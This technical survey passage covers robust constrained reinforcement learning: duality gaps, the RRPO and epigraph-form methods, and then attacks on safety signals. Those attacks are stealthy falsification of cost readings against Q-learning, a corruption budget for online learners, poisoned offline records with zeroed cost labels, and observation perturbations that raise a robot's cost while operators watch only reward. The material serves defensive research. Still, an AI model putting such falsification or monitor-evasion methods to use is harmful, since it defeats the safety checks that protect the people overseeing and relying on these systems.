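The middle row is the best permitted policy that uses the same odds at every working step. A multiplier method tries to find it by maximising working time plus λ times the surplus of inspection time over 0.1. Never requesting scores highest when λ is below 27/11, or about 2.45, and always requesting scores highest when λ is above it. At exactly 27/11, both extremes score 1.755 and the best permitted policy scores only 1.727, so no multiplier can select it. In the two-action problem with known costs, by contrast, the right mixture tied with the extremes at the critical multiplier.

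The difference of 3/110, about 0.027, is the duality gap. Ma and colleagues' figures give a gap of 21/22, but they require an inspection time of 1, and no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9. Their conclusion still holds after the correction, but the gap is much smaller.

The gap comes from using two worst models at once. For any single value of q, working time and inspection time add up to 2, so all policies lie on a straight line and mixtures of two policies lie between them. The guaranteed amounts add up to 2 only when x = 0. They trace a curve below the line between its endpoints, and the multiplier method effectively optimises over that line. Satheesh and colleagues conclude more generally that a policy that meets the limits with room to spare no longer ensures strong duality.

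A learner whose multiplier keeps moving will swing between always and never requesting an inspection, spending about 45% of its rounds always requesting. If an engineer stops it in the wrong round, the machine will never request an inspection. Averaging the action probabilities over rounds gives x = 0.45, which meets the requirement here and guarantees 1.711 of working time, slightly less than the best. But such averages can break the limits in other problems. A gap removes the usual reason to expect a multiplier algorithm to converge to a good policy, though Ma and colleagues note that it doesn't prove that every such algorithm fails to.

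### Working on whichever limit is broken

Ma and colleagues' own method, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), has no multiplier. It extends CRPO, which Xu and colleagues published in 2021. In each round, the learner estimates the policy's worst-case reward and its worst-case value on every constraint. If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance δ, the learner updates it to improve that constraint and ignores the reward. Otherwise, the learner updates it to improve the reward. RRPO adds to this rule by storing the best policy so far that passed all the constraints and using that policy's reward as a floor for later rounds. At the end, it returns the stored policy rather than the latest one.

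Each change multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that grows with the action's worst-case long-run value for the goal in hand:

$$\pi_{t+1}(a\,|\,s)\;\propto\;\pi_t(a\,|\,s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Q(s, a) is that value and η is a step size. The learner never adds reward and cost together, so it doesn't need strong duality.

The guarantee limits both the returned policy's shortfall in reward and its violation after T rounds. Each is at most the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√T and a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between two models' predictions for the same state and action. More training shrinks only the first term. Ma and colleagues left the second term out of an early version and added it after a discussion with reviewers exposed the error. The proof also assumes accurate estimates of the worst-case values and policies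 that keep visiting every state.

The second term, 4ℓc/(1 − γ)², can be large. Here ℓ measures how strongly the visited states change when the model changes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, total reward is at most 100, so the bound is useful only if ℓc is below 0.0025. But RRPO stores a policy only after checking its estimated constraint values, so with a small δ, any policy it returns is still close to the limits if the estimates are accurate. The designer just has no assurance that RRPO will find a policy to store.

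Ma and colleagues tested RRPO on a 4-by-6 grid with a short path and a long path to a target. The learner received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for landing on a block and −0.1 for any other move. Hitting a block or leaving the grid added 1 to the cost, and the limit on discounted cost was 0.2. Moves always worked as intended in training, but each slipped with probability 0.2 in the test. A single move with a 20% chance of landing on a block would use up the limit. After a million steps, RRPO had learned the long path, which stayed safe on the slippery grid, while CRPO, which considers only the nominal model, had learned the short path, which could break the limit.

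In the second test, a car with a weak engine had to build up speed to climb a hill. It lost 1 point for each step before reaching the goal and incurred a cost of 1 for each step at a speed above 0.06, with a cost limit of 4. RRPO and CRPO both met the limit under the training gravity of 0.0025. When gravity rose to 0.003, RRPO's policy incurred a much lower average cost than CRPO's over three runs. The third test used a simulated running robot with an energy limit. A robust learner without constraints scored highest but broke the limit. RRPO stayed within the limit and scored higher than a robust multiplier method.

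The result of the hill experiment also depends heavily on the size of the set. Ma and colleagues chose the radius, 0.0002, by hand from five candidates. Larger radii made the car too cautious, and smaller ones made RRPO behave like CRPO. Gravity is a single number that affects every state at once, so the rectangular set was only a stand-in for the real uncertainty. A designer who knew that gravity might rise by 20% could not have worked out from this that the radius should be 0.0002.

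### Fixing a reward target first

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, found that multiplier methods can also fail when the multiplier is correct. The problem is to minimise one cost, the objective, while keeping other costs within limits. In their example, one model is worst for the objective, another is worst for the constraint, and the current policy always takes action a₂. A small shift towards action a₁ lowers the objective under the first model and raises the constrained cost under the second by the same amount. With a multiplier of λ = 1 these changes cancel, so a method that improves the policy in small steps leaves it unchanged, even though always taking a₁ would give a lower total of the two costs.

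A slight change to the example turns this resting point into a trap, where every small move raises the total. Kitamura and colleagues proved that such traps exist for every discount factor γ and can leave the total at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) above its minimum. For γ = 0.9, that gap is about 1.7, on a scale where a single discounted cost can reach 10.

Their remedy is the epigraph form, a standard device from optimisation. Let f(π) be the worst-case objective cost and h(π) the largest violation of any limit. The original problem is equivalent to

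$$\min_b\; b\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\,\max\{f(\pi)-b,\;h(\pi)\}\le 0.$$

The method guesses a target b for the objective, then searches for a policy that minimizes the largest overshoot of the target or any limit. Each step reduces only the largest overshoot, so the method never adds gradients for different goals. It lowers the target if the search finds a policy with no overshoot and raises it otherwise, halving the remaining range of possible targets with each guess.

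The machine example works the same way with a reward target. To guarantee a working time of 1.75, the policy can request an inspection at most 38% of the time, but the inspection rule requires at least 42%, so the target is too high. A target of 1.70 allows requests up to 47% of the time, so some policy meets both the target and the rule. Repeatedly halving the interval between these targets leads to 1.727, the value that could not be found with any multiplier.

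The machine's policy is a single number, which makes the inner search easy. For larger problems, Kitamura and colleagues claimed a proof that small steps always succeed, but have since withdrawn it. Their 2026 paper gives a counterexample with three states and two models. Always taking a₂ has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and the two models tie for worst. A small change to this policy that lowers the cost under one model raises it by more under the other, so the search stays there, even though always taking a₁ has a worst-case cost of only 0.1. Choosing the largest overshoot prevents a conflict between summed goals, but a conflict can still arise between the costs under two equally bad models.

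They also proved that no repair can work in general, because with several constraints, finding a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard even for (s, a)-rectangular sets, and so is deciding whether any such policy meets all the limits. The original problem and the epigraph form are still equivalent. A failed search may mean that the target is out of reach or only that the search got stuck. For rectangular sets, a designer can still compute the worst-case cost of whatever policy the search returns, so losing the proof puts performance at risk more than safety.

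The 2024 experiments used randomly generated problems with five constraints and averaged results over ten runs. The method quickly found policies that met the limits at low cost in every setting. A multiplier method found none in a setting with a rectangular set, and averaging its policies failed in another setting with five separate models.

### Drawing a whole policy at random

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, recovered duality by enlarging the set of policies to include mixtures. At the start of each episode, the system draws one deterministic policy from a list with fixed probabilities and follows it throughout. A mixture's value is the average of its policies' worst-case values, weighted by those probabilities, with each policy evaluated under its own worst model. This definition makes every weighted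 average of two policies' values achievable, and strong duality holds if some mixture stays strictly within the limits.

In the machine example, the best mixture draws "always request" 45% of the time and "never request" otherwise. Its guaranteed inspection time is 0.45 × 0.222 = 0.1, and its guaranteed working time is 1.755, which closes the gap. But if an episode is the whole life of one machine, 55% of machines never request an inspection. The policy with x = 8/19 treats every machine alike and gives up less than 2% of the working time. Ma and colleagues object that the mixture solves a different problem from the classical one. The choice between the mixture and the single policy depends on whether it is enough for the safety limit to hold on average over episodes.

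Zhang and colleagues find the mixture by treating the problem as a repeated game. In each round, one player picks the deterministic policy with the best penalised score, and the other adjusts the multiplier. The result is an even mixture of all the policies picked. The first player's task is hard because the penalised score still combines different worst models. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve such tasks by choosing the best action in each state separately, but they proved that this approach doesn't carry over to general sets of models. They gave a complete, efficient solution for R-contamination and tested it on a car-racing task.

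### Policies that remember what they have spent

All three responses look for policies that choose actions from the current state alone. In robust problems without constraints, this restriction loses no reward if the set of models is (s, a)-rectangular. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) shows that the restriction can lose reward once there is a constraint.

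In one example, the system moves from the start to one of two states, each with nominal probability 0.5. One state gives a point of reward and the other a point of safety. Both lead to a final state, where action *a* earns a point of reward and action *b* a point of safety. The policy must guarantee one expected point of safety. A policy with memory can choose *b* if it has collected the reward point and *a* if it has collected the safety point, so it ends every episode with one point of each, whatever the true probabilities are.

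A policy without memory must play b with a fixed probability. Suppose the true odds may be anywhere from 40:60 to 60:40. In the worst case for safety, the middle state supplies only 0.4 points, so the policy must play b 60% of the time. In the worst case for reward, it gets 0.4 points from the middle state and 0.4 from playing a, for a total of 0.8, while the policy with memory gets 1. If the odds are known to be even, the two policies get the same reward.

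Ganguly and Ghosh add the remaining safety requirement to the state, so that the policy can react to it without storing the whole history. For tasks of fixed length H, they divide the possible requirements into about 2H/ε levels, where ε is the desired accuracy. The number of simulator samples their method needs grows in proportion to H⁵/ε². The safety reading becomes part of the policy's input as well as its constraint. If the reading in the middle state wrongly shows a safety point, the policy will choose action a and finish with no safety points.

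### A false reading under every model

All these methods take the cost function as given and treat only the transitions as uncertain, so they don't help with the meter in the two-action problem, which reads half the true cost. That problem has only one state, so the uncertainty set contains a single model, and a robust learner will break the true limit just as an ordinary one does.

This can also happen on the grid. If the sensors record nothing when the robot hits the blocks beside the short path, that path has a measured cost of zero on both dry and slippery floors. The cost limit would then not lead RRPO to choose the longer path. If the sensors record some of the cost but not all of it, and the real floor is drier than the worst model, the margin for slipping may absorb some of the error. But the margin is a multiple of the recorded cost, so it is zero when the recorded cost is zero.

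*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) notes that earlier operations research on CMDPs mostly dealt with uncertain costs, such as costs known only to lie in an interval, because uncertain transitions make the problem much harder to compute.

The reason for this difference lies in how often a policy visits each state and action. Suppose the dynamics are known, and let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. Its expected cost under a cost function c is the sum of μ(s, a)c(s, a), which is linear in μ. Now let 𝒞 be a closed, bounded and convex set of cost functions that might be true given the readings. The worst-case cost is

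$$F(\mu)=\max_{c\in\mathcal C}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Take two policies with frequencies μ₁ and μ₂ and a weight θ between 0 and 1. Then

$$F(\theta\mu_1+(1-\theta)\mu_2)\le\theta F(\mu_1)+(1-\theta)F(\mu_2),$$

because on the left one cost function must serve for both policies, while on the right each policy faces its own worst one. So F is convex. The frequencies that policies can achieve also form a convex set, and the reward is linear in them. The designer is therefore maximising a linear function over a convex set under a convex limit. Strong duality holds for such problems if at least one policy stays strictly below the limit for every cost function in 𝒞.

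The argument fails when the dynamics are uncertain, because the same policy then has different frequencies under different models. In the machine example, to have frequencies halfway between those of "never request" and "always request", a policy must request 47% of the time if q = 0.25 and 42% of the time if q = 0.75, so no single value of x works for both. Kitamura and colleagues find the same contrast for algorithms. With known dynamics and uncertain costs, small steps lead to the best policy, provided that every state is a possible starting point. If the transitions are also uncertain, the problem can again be NP-hard.

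### Adding the error bound to the reading

The simplest set of cost functions gives each reading ĉ(s, a) its own error bound ε(s, a). Frequencies are never negative, so the worst case puts every true cost at the top of its range:

$$\max_{|c-\hat c|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\big[\hat c(s,a)+\varepsilon(s,a)\big].$$

The designer can add each reading's error bound to the reading and then run an ordinary constrained learner. With the half-reading meter, error bounds of 0.5 on A and 0 on B restore A's cost to 1, and the learner plays A 20% of the time, which is correct. Subtracting a single bound of 0.5 from the limit would rule out every policy.

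The correction is the same under every model of the dynamics, so a designer who is uncertain about both the dynamics and the readings can correct the readings first and then apply a method such as RRPO. The correction also works against an attacker who changes the readings from round to round, as long as each change stays within its bound, because no corrected reading will be below the true cost. Even small corrections add up. On the grid, 0.02 per move would use up nearly the whole limit in ten moves.

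A designer who knows how errors are related can allow policies that separate bounds on each action's cost would forbid. Suppose two actions each earn a reward of 1 and have a measured cost of 0.1, but different sensors measure them. At most one sensor is faulty, and a faulty sensor reads 0.2 too low. Always using one action has a worst-case cost of 0.3, which breaks the limit of 0.2. Using each action half the time has a worst-case cost of 0.2, because a faulty sensor would affect only half the measurements. Separate bounds would put the cost of each action at 0.3 and forbid this policy. Duality still holds even though the two possible faults don't form a convex set, because adding all mixtures of them leaves the worst case unchanged.

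Every version of the remedy depends on bounds that hold for the actions the learner comes to prefer. However small the meter's average error, the bound must be 1 for both the hundredth version of A and the action that unplugs the meter. If a designer thinks of unplugging and enters that bound, the learner will count the action as fully harmful. Otherwise, the action keeps its reading of zero and remains the most attractive one available.

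## Cost readings falsified while the policy is learning

A bound on the error in each cost reading helps only if no error can exceed it. An attacker who breaks into the safety channel during training can choose which readings to change, and may leave nearly all of them correct. If a drone's cost depends on its distance from a target, for example, an attacker can change that cost by faking its GPS signal, without touching the drone. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out what such an attacker can achieve against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

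### Q-learning with false costs

Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. This is its estimate of the total discounted cost of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The correct numbers satisfy

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\,|\,s,a)\,\min_b Q(s',b).$$

The learner knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities. Each time it tries an action, it moves the number stored for that action in the current state slightly towards the cost reading plus γ times the lowest number stored for the next state. The finished policy takes the action with the lowest number in each state.

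Huang and Zhu call an attack stealthy if the same state and action always produce the same false reading, which makes the attack hard to detect. They proved that under any stealthy attack with bounded false costs, Q-learning still converges, but to the exact solution for the false costs. A stable training curve is therefore not evidence that the cost readings were correct.

If no reading is off by more than ε, no Q-value ends up off by more than ε/(1 − γ). In a later chapter, *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, Huang and Zhu (2020) proved a similar bound for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the cost of one fixed policy instead of searching for the best one.

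This bound gives the learner some protection against small falsifications. To make the learner adopt a particular policy, an attacker must alter at least one reading by (1 − γ)D or more, where D is the smallest change in the Q-values that would make the learner choose that policy. Huang and Zhu call the set of smaller falsifications the robust region.

Their example is a hydroelectric reservoir with three water levels and one valve, which feeds a turbine. Negative costs are profits from electricity.

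| Water level | Cost with valve shut | Cost with valve open |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 30 | −5 |
| Medium | 6 | −10 |
| Low | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.8, the best policy opens the valve at the full and medium levels and shuts it at the low level. The attacker wants it shut when the reservoir is full, so that the water overflows. At the full level, the Q-values are 8.71 for shutting the valve and −26.61 for opening it. Moving each by half the gap makes them equal, so D is 17.66 and the radius of the robust region is 0.2 × 17.66, or about 3.53. An attacker who can shift each reading by at most 3.5 cannot cause the overflow.

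The attack is harder than the radius suggests. Even an attacker who can change every reading must shift some of them by 17.66, five times the radius. An attacker who can falsify only the overflow cost must lower that reading from 30 to below −5.3. A simple plausibility check would catch this, because a negative cost would mean that flooding made a profit.

But the attacker doesn't always have to falsify the reading for the decision it wants to change. Huang and Zhu showed that false readings at the full level alone can make the learner open the valve at the low level too, whatever the true costs at the other levels. If both actions at the full level appear to have very high costs, the learner drains the reservoir at all the other levels to keep it from filling. This attack requires very large false costs, and whether it works depends only on the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

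### A binding cost limit has no robust region

In these results, the learner minimises the cost, with no separate reward and no limit on the cost. The ε/(1 − γ) bound on accumulated error also holds for constrained problems.

There is no robust region when the limit is binding. In the reservoir, the best action beats the alternative by a clear margin, so a small error doesn't change which action is best. A constrained learner's multiplier settles where two actions score the same, as A and B do at λ = 1 in the two-action problem, so D and the radius are both zero. If the meter reads 0.99 for A instead of 1, the learner plays A 20.2% of the time, and the true cost exceeds the limit of 0.2. Any under-reading causes a violation, though a small under-reading causes only a small one.

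### Regret, violation and a budget for the attacker

A stealthy attacker uses the same false costs throughout training, but another attacker might falsify only a few readings, timed to do the most damage. Researchers in online learning study such cases by scoring the learner on every round of training rather than on its final policy.

Training lasts T rounds. In round t, the learner picks a policy π_t, which has an expected cost c_t(π_t). Regret is the learner's total shortfall in reward compared with the best fixed policy whose average cost over all T rounds is within the limit. Positive violation adds up the excess cost of the rounds that break the limit:

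$$V_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\{0,\;c_t(\pi_t)-d\}.$$

Rounds below the limit do not offset rounds above it, just as driving with extra care on Tuesday does not undo a crash on Monday. The aim is to keep both totals sublinear, meaning that they grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so their averages per round shrink towards zero.

The corruption budget C measures how much the costs change over time:

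$$C=\min_{c}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a |c_t(a)-c(a)|.$$

Here c is the fixed cost function that best fits the rounds. C = 50 whether one action's cost is off by 1 in 50 rounds or by 0.01 in 5,000 rounds. The budget caps the total change, whereas the uncertainty sets of robust CMDPs cap the error at each state and action.

### Why no learner can cope with arbitrary costs

*Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* (Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, 2009) proves that no learner can keep both regret and violation sublinear when an opponent can choose the costs freely in every round. The proof uses a game with two actions, two kinds of round and a limit of 0 on average cost. The names in the table are only labels.

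| Learner's action | Easy round | Hard round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | reward 1, cost −1 | reward 1, cost 1 |
| Cautious | reward 0, cost −1 | reward −1, cost −1 |

The opponent starts with hard rounds and keeps playing them until the learner has been cautious at least a quarter of the time. If the learner never reaches that share, the average cost stays above 0.5 and the violation grows in proportion to T.

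If it does happen, the opponent adds an equal number of easy rounds. Half the rounds so far are then easy, so always being bold would have given an average cost of exactly 0 and an average reward of 1. The learner was cautious in at least an eighth of all rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8. The opponent then starts again with hard rounds, and the learner falls behind by a fixed share each time.

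The learner should be cautious if the hard rounds continue but not if easy ones follow, and it must choose before it knows which will happen. *Lazy Lagrangians with Predictions for Online Learning* (2022) contains a proof that this conflict remains even if the learner sees each round's reward and cost functions before it acts, because it still doesn't know what later rounds will bring.

Mannor and colleagues also found what average reward a learner can guarantee. In this game, it is 1 minus the share of hard rounds, or 0.5 when half the rounds are hard. No learner can guarantee more while respecting the limit.

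### Widening the error bars by the budget

The opponent in this game changes the costs in a constant fraction of the rounds, so C grows in proportion to T. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a learner can do much better when C is small. Each round in that paper is an episode of L steps in a CMDP with unknown transition probabilities, and the learner sees rewards and costs only for the state-action pairs it visits. The paper's C covers changes in rewards as well as costs.

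Their first algorithm assumes that the learner knows C. For each state and action, it averages the readings from N visits and puts an error bar around the average:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\cdots)}{2N}}+\frac{C}{N}+\frac{C}{T}.$$

The first term covers random noise. The second covers corruption, which can move the average of N readings by at most C/N if it changes them by a total of C. The third covers the gap between the fixed reference costs and the average costs that define the benchmark. With C = 50, the allowance for corruption alone is 0.5 after an action has been tried 100 times and 0.01 after 5,000.

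The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest plausible reward among those whose lowest plausible cost is within the limit. The best permitted policy therefore stays available, but the algorithm may break the limit while it learns which actions are harmful. As readings accumulate, the error bars shrink, and both regret and positive violation stay within order √T + C, ignoring logarithms and factors for the size of the problem.

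If the guess for C is too low, the bound on violation still holds, but the algorithm may rule out the best policy, and the bound on regret may fail. If the guess is too high, the wider error bars admit more harmful policies, and the bound on violation grows with the guess.

When C is unknown, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm, each with a different guess for C (2, 4, 8 and so on). For T = 10,000, that takes 14 copies. A master program picks one copy in each round, favouring those with high reward and low violation. The penalty on violation must be high enough; otherwise, it may favour copies with large guesses that earn their reward from harmful policies.

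A penalty of L/ρ per unit of violation is enough to offset any reward gained by breaking the limit, where the reward per step is at most 1 and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit. This is because mixing in the safest policy removes a violation of v and lowers reward by at most vL/ρ. The master program achieves the same order of regret and violation, √T + C, without requiring C as an input, but it does require ρ or a lower bound on it.

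### When the learner sees only the cost of its own action

The 2024 budget includes changes in rewards, so its bound is useless when rewards vary freely. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction for bandits, which are problems with a single state. Its C counts only changes in costs, and rewards may change arbitrarily.

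With full feedback, the learner sees the reward and cost of every action after each round. Regret and positive violation are then both of order √T + C. If the learner sees only the cost of the action it took, violation is still of order √T + C, but the bound on regret rises to √T + C√T.

The difference comes from the C/N term. Under full feedback, N is the number of rounds so far for every action, so the effect of corruption fades even for actions the learner avoids. Without full feedback, an action's N grows only when the learner takes it. A few false alarms can make a good action appear to break the limit, and if the changing rewards also give the learner no reason to return to that action, its estimate stays wrong.

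To prevent this, the learner first tries each action about √T times. Corruption can then shift an estimate by at most about C/√T, which can reduce total reward over T rounds by up to about C√T. In the 2024 setting, a small C also meant nearly constant rewards, so the learner could settle on the best actions and keep sampling them. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues conjecture that some extra regret is unavoidable when rewards change freely.

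For T = 10,000, √T is 100. The table shows the resulting orders of magnitude, without constants or logarithms.

| Bound | C = 50 | C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Violation, either kind of feedback | 150 | 5,100 |
| Regret, every action's cost seen | 150 | 5,100 |
| Regret, only the chosen action's cost seen | 5,100 | 500,100 |

A round can add at most 1 to each total, so neither can exceed 10,000, and the last figure is no guarantee. The learner may break the limit by an average of 0.015 per round when C = 50 and 0.51 per round when C = 5,000.

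The constants matter a lot at this scale. With two actions, one limit and the proof's failure parameter set to 0.05, the full-feedback bound on violation is about 6,300 for C = 50 and about 5,700 with no corruption. The bound on regret is above 10,000 even at C = 0, and becomes informative only after about 50,000 rounds. The results show how performance scales with T and C, but they don't give a useful guarantee for a short training run.

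### When only the reading is false

In all these models, the changing costs are real. If the floor is wet in one round, the robot causes more collisions in that round, and the violation includes them. When someone falsifies a meter, the true cost function c stays the same and only the reading ĉ_t changes. To adapt the results, let C be the total distance between the readings and the truth:

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a|\hat c_t(a)-c(a)|.$$

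In any round, the true excess is at most the measured excess plus the error in the reading:

$$\max\{0,\,c(\pi_t)-d\}\;\le\;\max\{0,\,\hat c_t(\pi_t)-d\}+|\hat c_t(\pi_t)-c(\pi_t)|.$$

The errors total at most C over all rounds, so the true violation exceeds the measured violation by at most C. The theorems bound the measured violation, so adding C to their bound gives a bound on the true violation. In the table, this raises the bound from 150 to 200 for C = 50. For C = 5,000, the bound becomes 10,100, which is more than the largest possible violation.

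C can be large even when the readings never change. The meter that reads half of A's cost is off by 0.5 in every round, a total of 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that judged corruption by how much the readings varied would estimate it at zero, while the true cost would be twice the limit, for a total violation of about 2,000. The designer has to know from some other source how much an attacker could have changed the readings.

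The theorems' assumptions must also hold for the readings. The 2026 full-feedback result requires one fixed mix of actions whose reading is strictly below the limit in every round. In the two-action problem, the attacker can break this assumption by raising B's reading to just over 0.2 in a single round, which uses little more than 0.2 of the budget. The 2024 method for unknown C requires a margin below the limit only on average over the rounds, and a small budget cannot remove that margin.

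Some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable. In *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an attacker reduces every reward signal to zero until the budget runs out, so the learner learns nothing for about C rounds. The same attack works on costs. If A's cost reads zero for the first C rounds, the learner cannot tell whether A is harmless. In each of those rounds, playing A breaks the limit by up to 0.8 if A is harmful, and avoiding A loses 1 point of reward if A is harmless. Regret in the harmless case and violation in the harmful case therefore add up to at least 0.8C.

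The regret bound needs more work, because the theorems compare the learner with the best policy that the readings permit. False alarms can exclude the best policy that the true costs permit, and low regret against a worse policy doesn't show that the learner did well. Work on bandits without constraints avoids this problem by defining regret in terms of the true rewards. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) does this even though its adversary changes the rewards that the learner sees.

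For a cost limit, slack solves the problem if C is small enough. Suppose some safe policy has a true cost at least ρ below the limit. Any policy's average reading is at most C/T too high, so mixing the safe policy into the best truly permitted one with weight C/(ρT) keeps the average reading within the limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the mixture loses at most C/ρ in total reward. Regret against the true benchmark therefore exceeds the stated bound by at most C/ρ.

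In the two-action problem, ρ is 0.2, so the extra regret is at most 250 for C = 50. For C = 5,000, the weight would have to be 2.5, which is impossible. Any budget above 2,000 lets the attacker push B's reading over the limit in every round, so no policy passes.

### An attacker who sees the action first

The results so far assume that the adversary fixes each round's costs before the learner acts. The adversary's budget therefore includes changes to the costs of actions the learner doesn't take. An attacker inside the safety channel may be able to wait until the learner acts and alter only the reading for that action.

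An attacker who can wait to see whether the learner chooses A needs a much smaller budget than one who must commit in advance. Suppose the learner tries A once in every hundred rounds. To hide A's cost for 10,000 rounds, an attacker who commits in advance uses a budget of 10,000, while one who waits alters only 100 readings.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies this stronger attacker in a setting with rewards but no safety limit. With K actions and a known attack budget C, attacks add a term of order KC to the learner's usual regret from finding the best action. The paper also proves that the two kinds of attacker are fundamentally different, so a bound for the weaker one doesn't automatically cover the stronger one.

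The expected error in the reading for the policy the learner plays is still at most the amount of budget the attacker is expected to use in that round, so true violation still exceeds measured violation by at most C on average. But the bound on measured violation depends on the larger budget, which is 10,000 in the example. A designer who faces this attacker needs a new proof of that bound.

### Poisoned records

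Many safe-learning methods avoid risky trial and error by training only on recorded behaviour, so an attacker needs access to the records just once. The damage again depends on how many correct readings there are for the targeted action. Suppose a dataset has 100 correct records of a dangerous manoeuvre with a cost of 1, and an attacker adds 900 with a cost of 0. The manoeuvre's average recorded cost falls from 1 to 0.1. If the dataset now has 18,000 records in total, the attacker has supplied only 5% of them.

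In *Safe-RULE*, Jiang, Zhu and Kong (2026) tested such attacks on four simulated robot tasks. They trained attack policies to seek high cost, high reward regardless of cost, or low reward. They recorded how these policies behaved, set every cost label in the recordings to zero, and added the recordings to the training data, where they made up 5% or 15% of the total. They then trained policies on the poisoned data using four existing methods and a cost limit of 10. Of the 96 combinations of method, task, attack and poison share, 77 produced a policy that exceeded the limit.

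Some of the others were useless. With one method, CPQ, the poisoned policies on a walking-robot task had a cost of zero but a reward of about −3,000.

Their remedy is unlearning, which updates the trained policy to remove the influence of particular records without retraining from scratch. On the clean data, the learner trains as usual. On the poisoned data, it lowers its estimates of reward and raises its estimates of cost to just above the limit. It then adjusts the policy to match. The table shows how many of each method's 24 policies broke the limit before and after 5,000 of these updates.

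| Training method | Over the limit before | Over the limit after |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 23 | 16 |
| CPQ | 10 | 1 |
| BEAR-Lag | 20 | 2 |
| COptiDICE | 24 | 12 |

In the most extreme case, a BEAR-Lag policy's cost fell from 520 to 2.3 with only a small loss of reward. But 31 of the 96 policies still exceeded the cost limit. One BCQ-Lag policy's cost fell from 136 to 34, which is still more than three times the limit.

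It is also unclear how much the corrected cost estimates contribute. Jiang and colleagues tested a version that adjusted only the policy, without correcting the corrupted reward and cost estimates. In 16 comparisons with this version, the full method had a lower cost in seven, a higher cost in eight and the same cost in one. Part of the policy update could also be dangerous if the robot meets states from the poisoned records in use. In those states, the update pushes the policy towards actions with high predicted cost to move it away from the poisoned behaviour.

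The method assumes that the designer knows which records are false, whether they came from a hacker or from human raters with a stake in the result. A designer who knows this could also delete the false records and retrain, but unlearning is faster. For CPQ, retraining took 132 to 276 minutes, depending on the task, and unlearning took 5.5 to 9.2 minutes. Any unflagged false record stays in the clean set, and the unlearning procedure trains on it again.

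## Simulated robots whose observations are perturbed

A policy can meet its cost limit throughout training, with every cost reading correct, and still become unsafe in use because it chooses actions from observations that may be slightly wrong. Suppose a robot car earns a point for each metre it drives and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 1.5 metres per second. A well-trained policy keeps the car just below that speed. If the speedometer then starts to read 0.05 metres per second too low, the policy accelerates until the speedometer reads just below 1.5 again, and the car exceeds the speed limit at every step.

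*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) started this line of research. It examined how much false observations could raise a policy's cost, whereas earlier work had mostly measured how much they could reduce its reward. In the paper's model, an attacker replaces the true state s with a false state ν(s) at each step, changing no coordinate by more than ε. The policy chooses its action based on ν(s), but the robot moves from s. The attacker can't alter the robot, the reward or the cost.

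### Why more reward means more cost

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that stays within the cost limit. In the two-action problem, every policy that plays A more than 20% of the time is tempting. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit can earn more than the best one.

This lets an attacker cause harm without considering cost. A policy acting on false observations still maps true states to actions, so it is itself a policy. If the false observations make an optimal policy earn more than before, the resulting behaviour is tempting and must break the limit. The attack is also hard to notice, because operators usually watch for a drop in performance, using measures that are easy to monitor, such as speed and distance to a goal. A collision sensor may show nothing until the crash.

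Optimal policies are also vulnerable because they leave no margin below the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, the supposedly best policy has an expected cost of 3, and a tempting policy has an expected cost of 13. A designer could toss a biased coin before each episode and follow the tempting policy 20% of the time. The expected cost would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5, which is permitted, and the reward would be higher. The first policy was therefore not the best. The same argument works for any unused margin, so if tempting policies exist, the best policy's expected cost equals the limit exactly. Any perturbation that raises the expected cost, even slightly, then causes a violation. (The proof allows policies that toss such a coin, like the mixtures of Zhang and colleagues.)

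Both results apply to exactly optimal policies. A suboptimal policy can gain reward under attack and stay within the limit. The policies in the experiments had average costs between 0 and 4.6, below their limit of 5, so the boundary argument doesn't fully explain why they failed. The speedometer example suggests another reason. A car that always drives just under the speed limit has a cost of zero, but a small error in its speed reading can add a cost at every step.

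### Attacks on six tasks

Liu and colleagues trained simulated cars, drones and legged robots called ants on two tasks each. In the Run task, a robot earned reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurred costs for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earned reward for following a circle that extended beyond a safe region, and incurred a cost for each step outside the region. The learning algorithm was a multiplier method with control terms added to reduce overshoot. The researchers trained each method with 5 random seeds and tested each policy for 50 episodes per attack, with ε = 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots.

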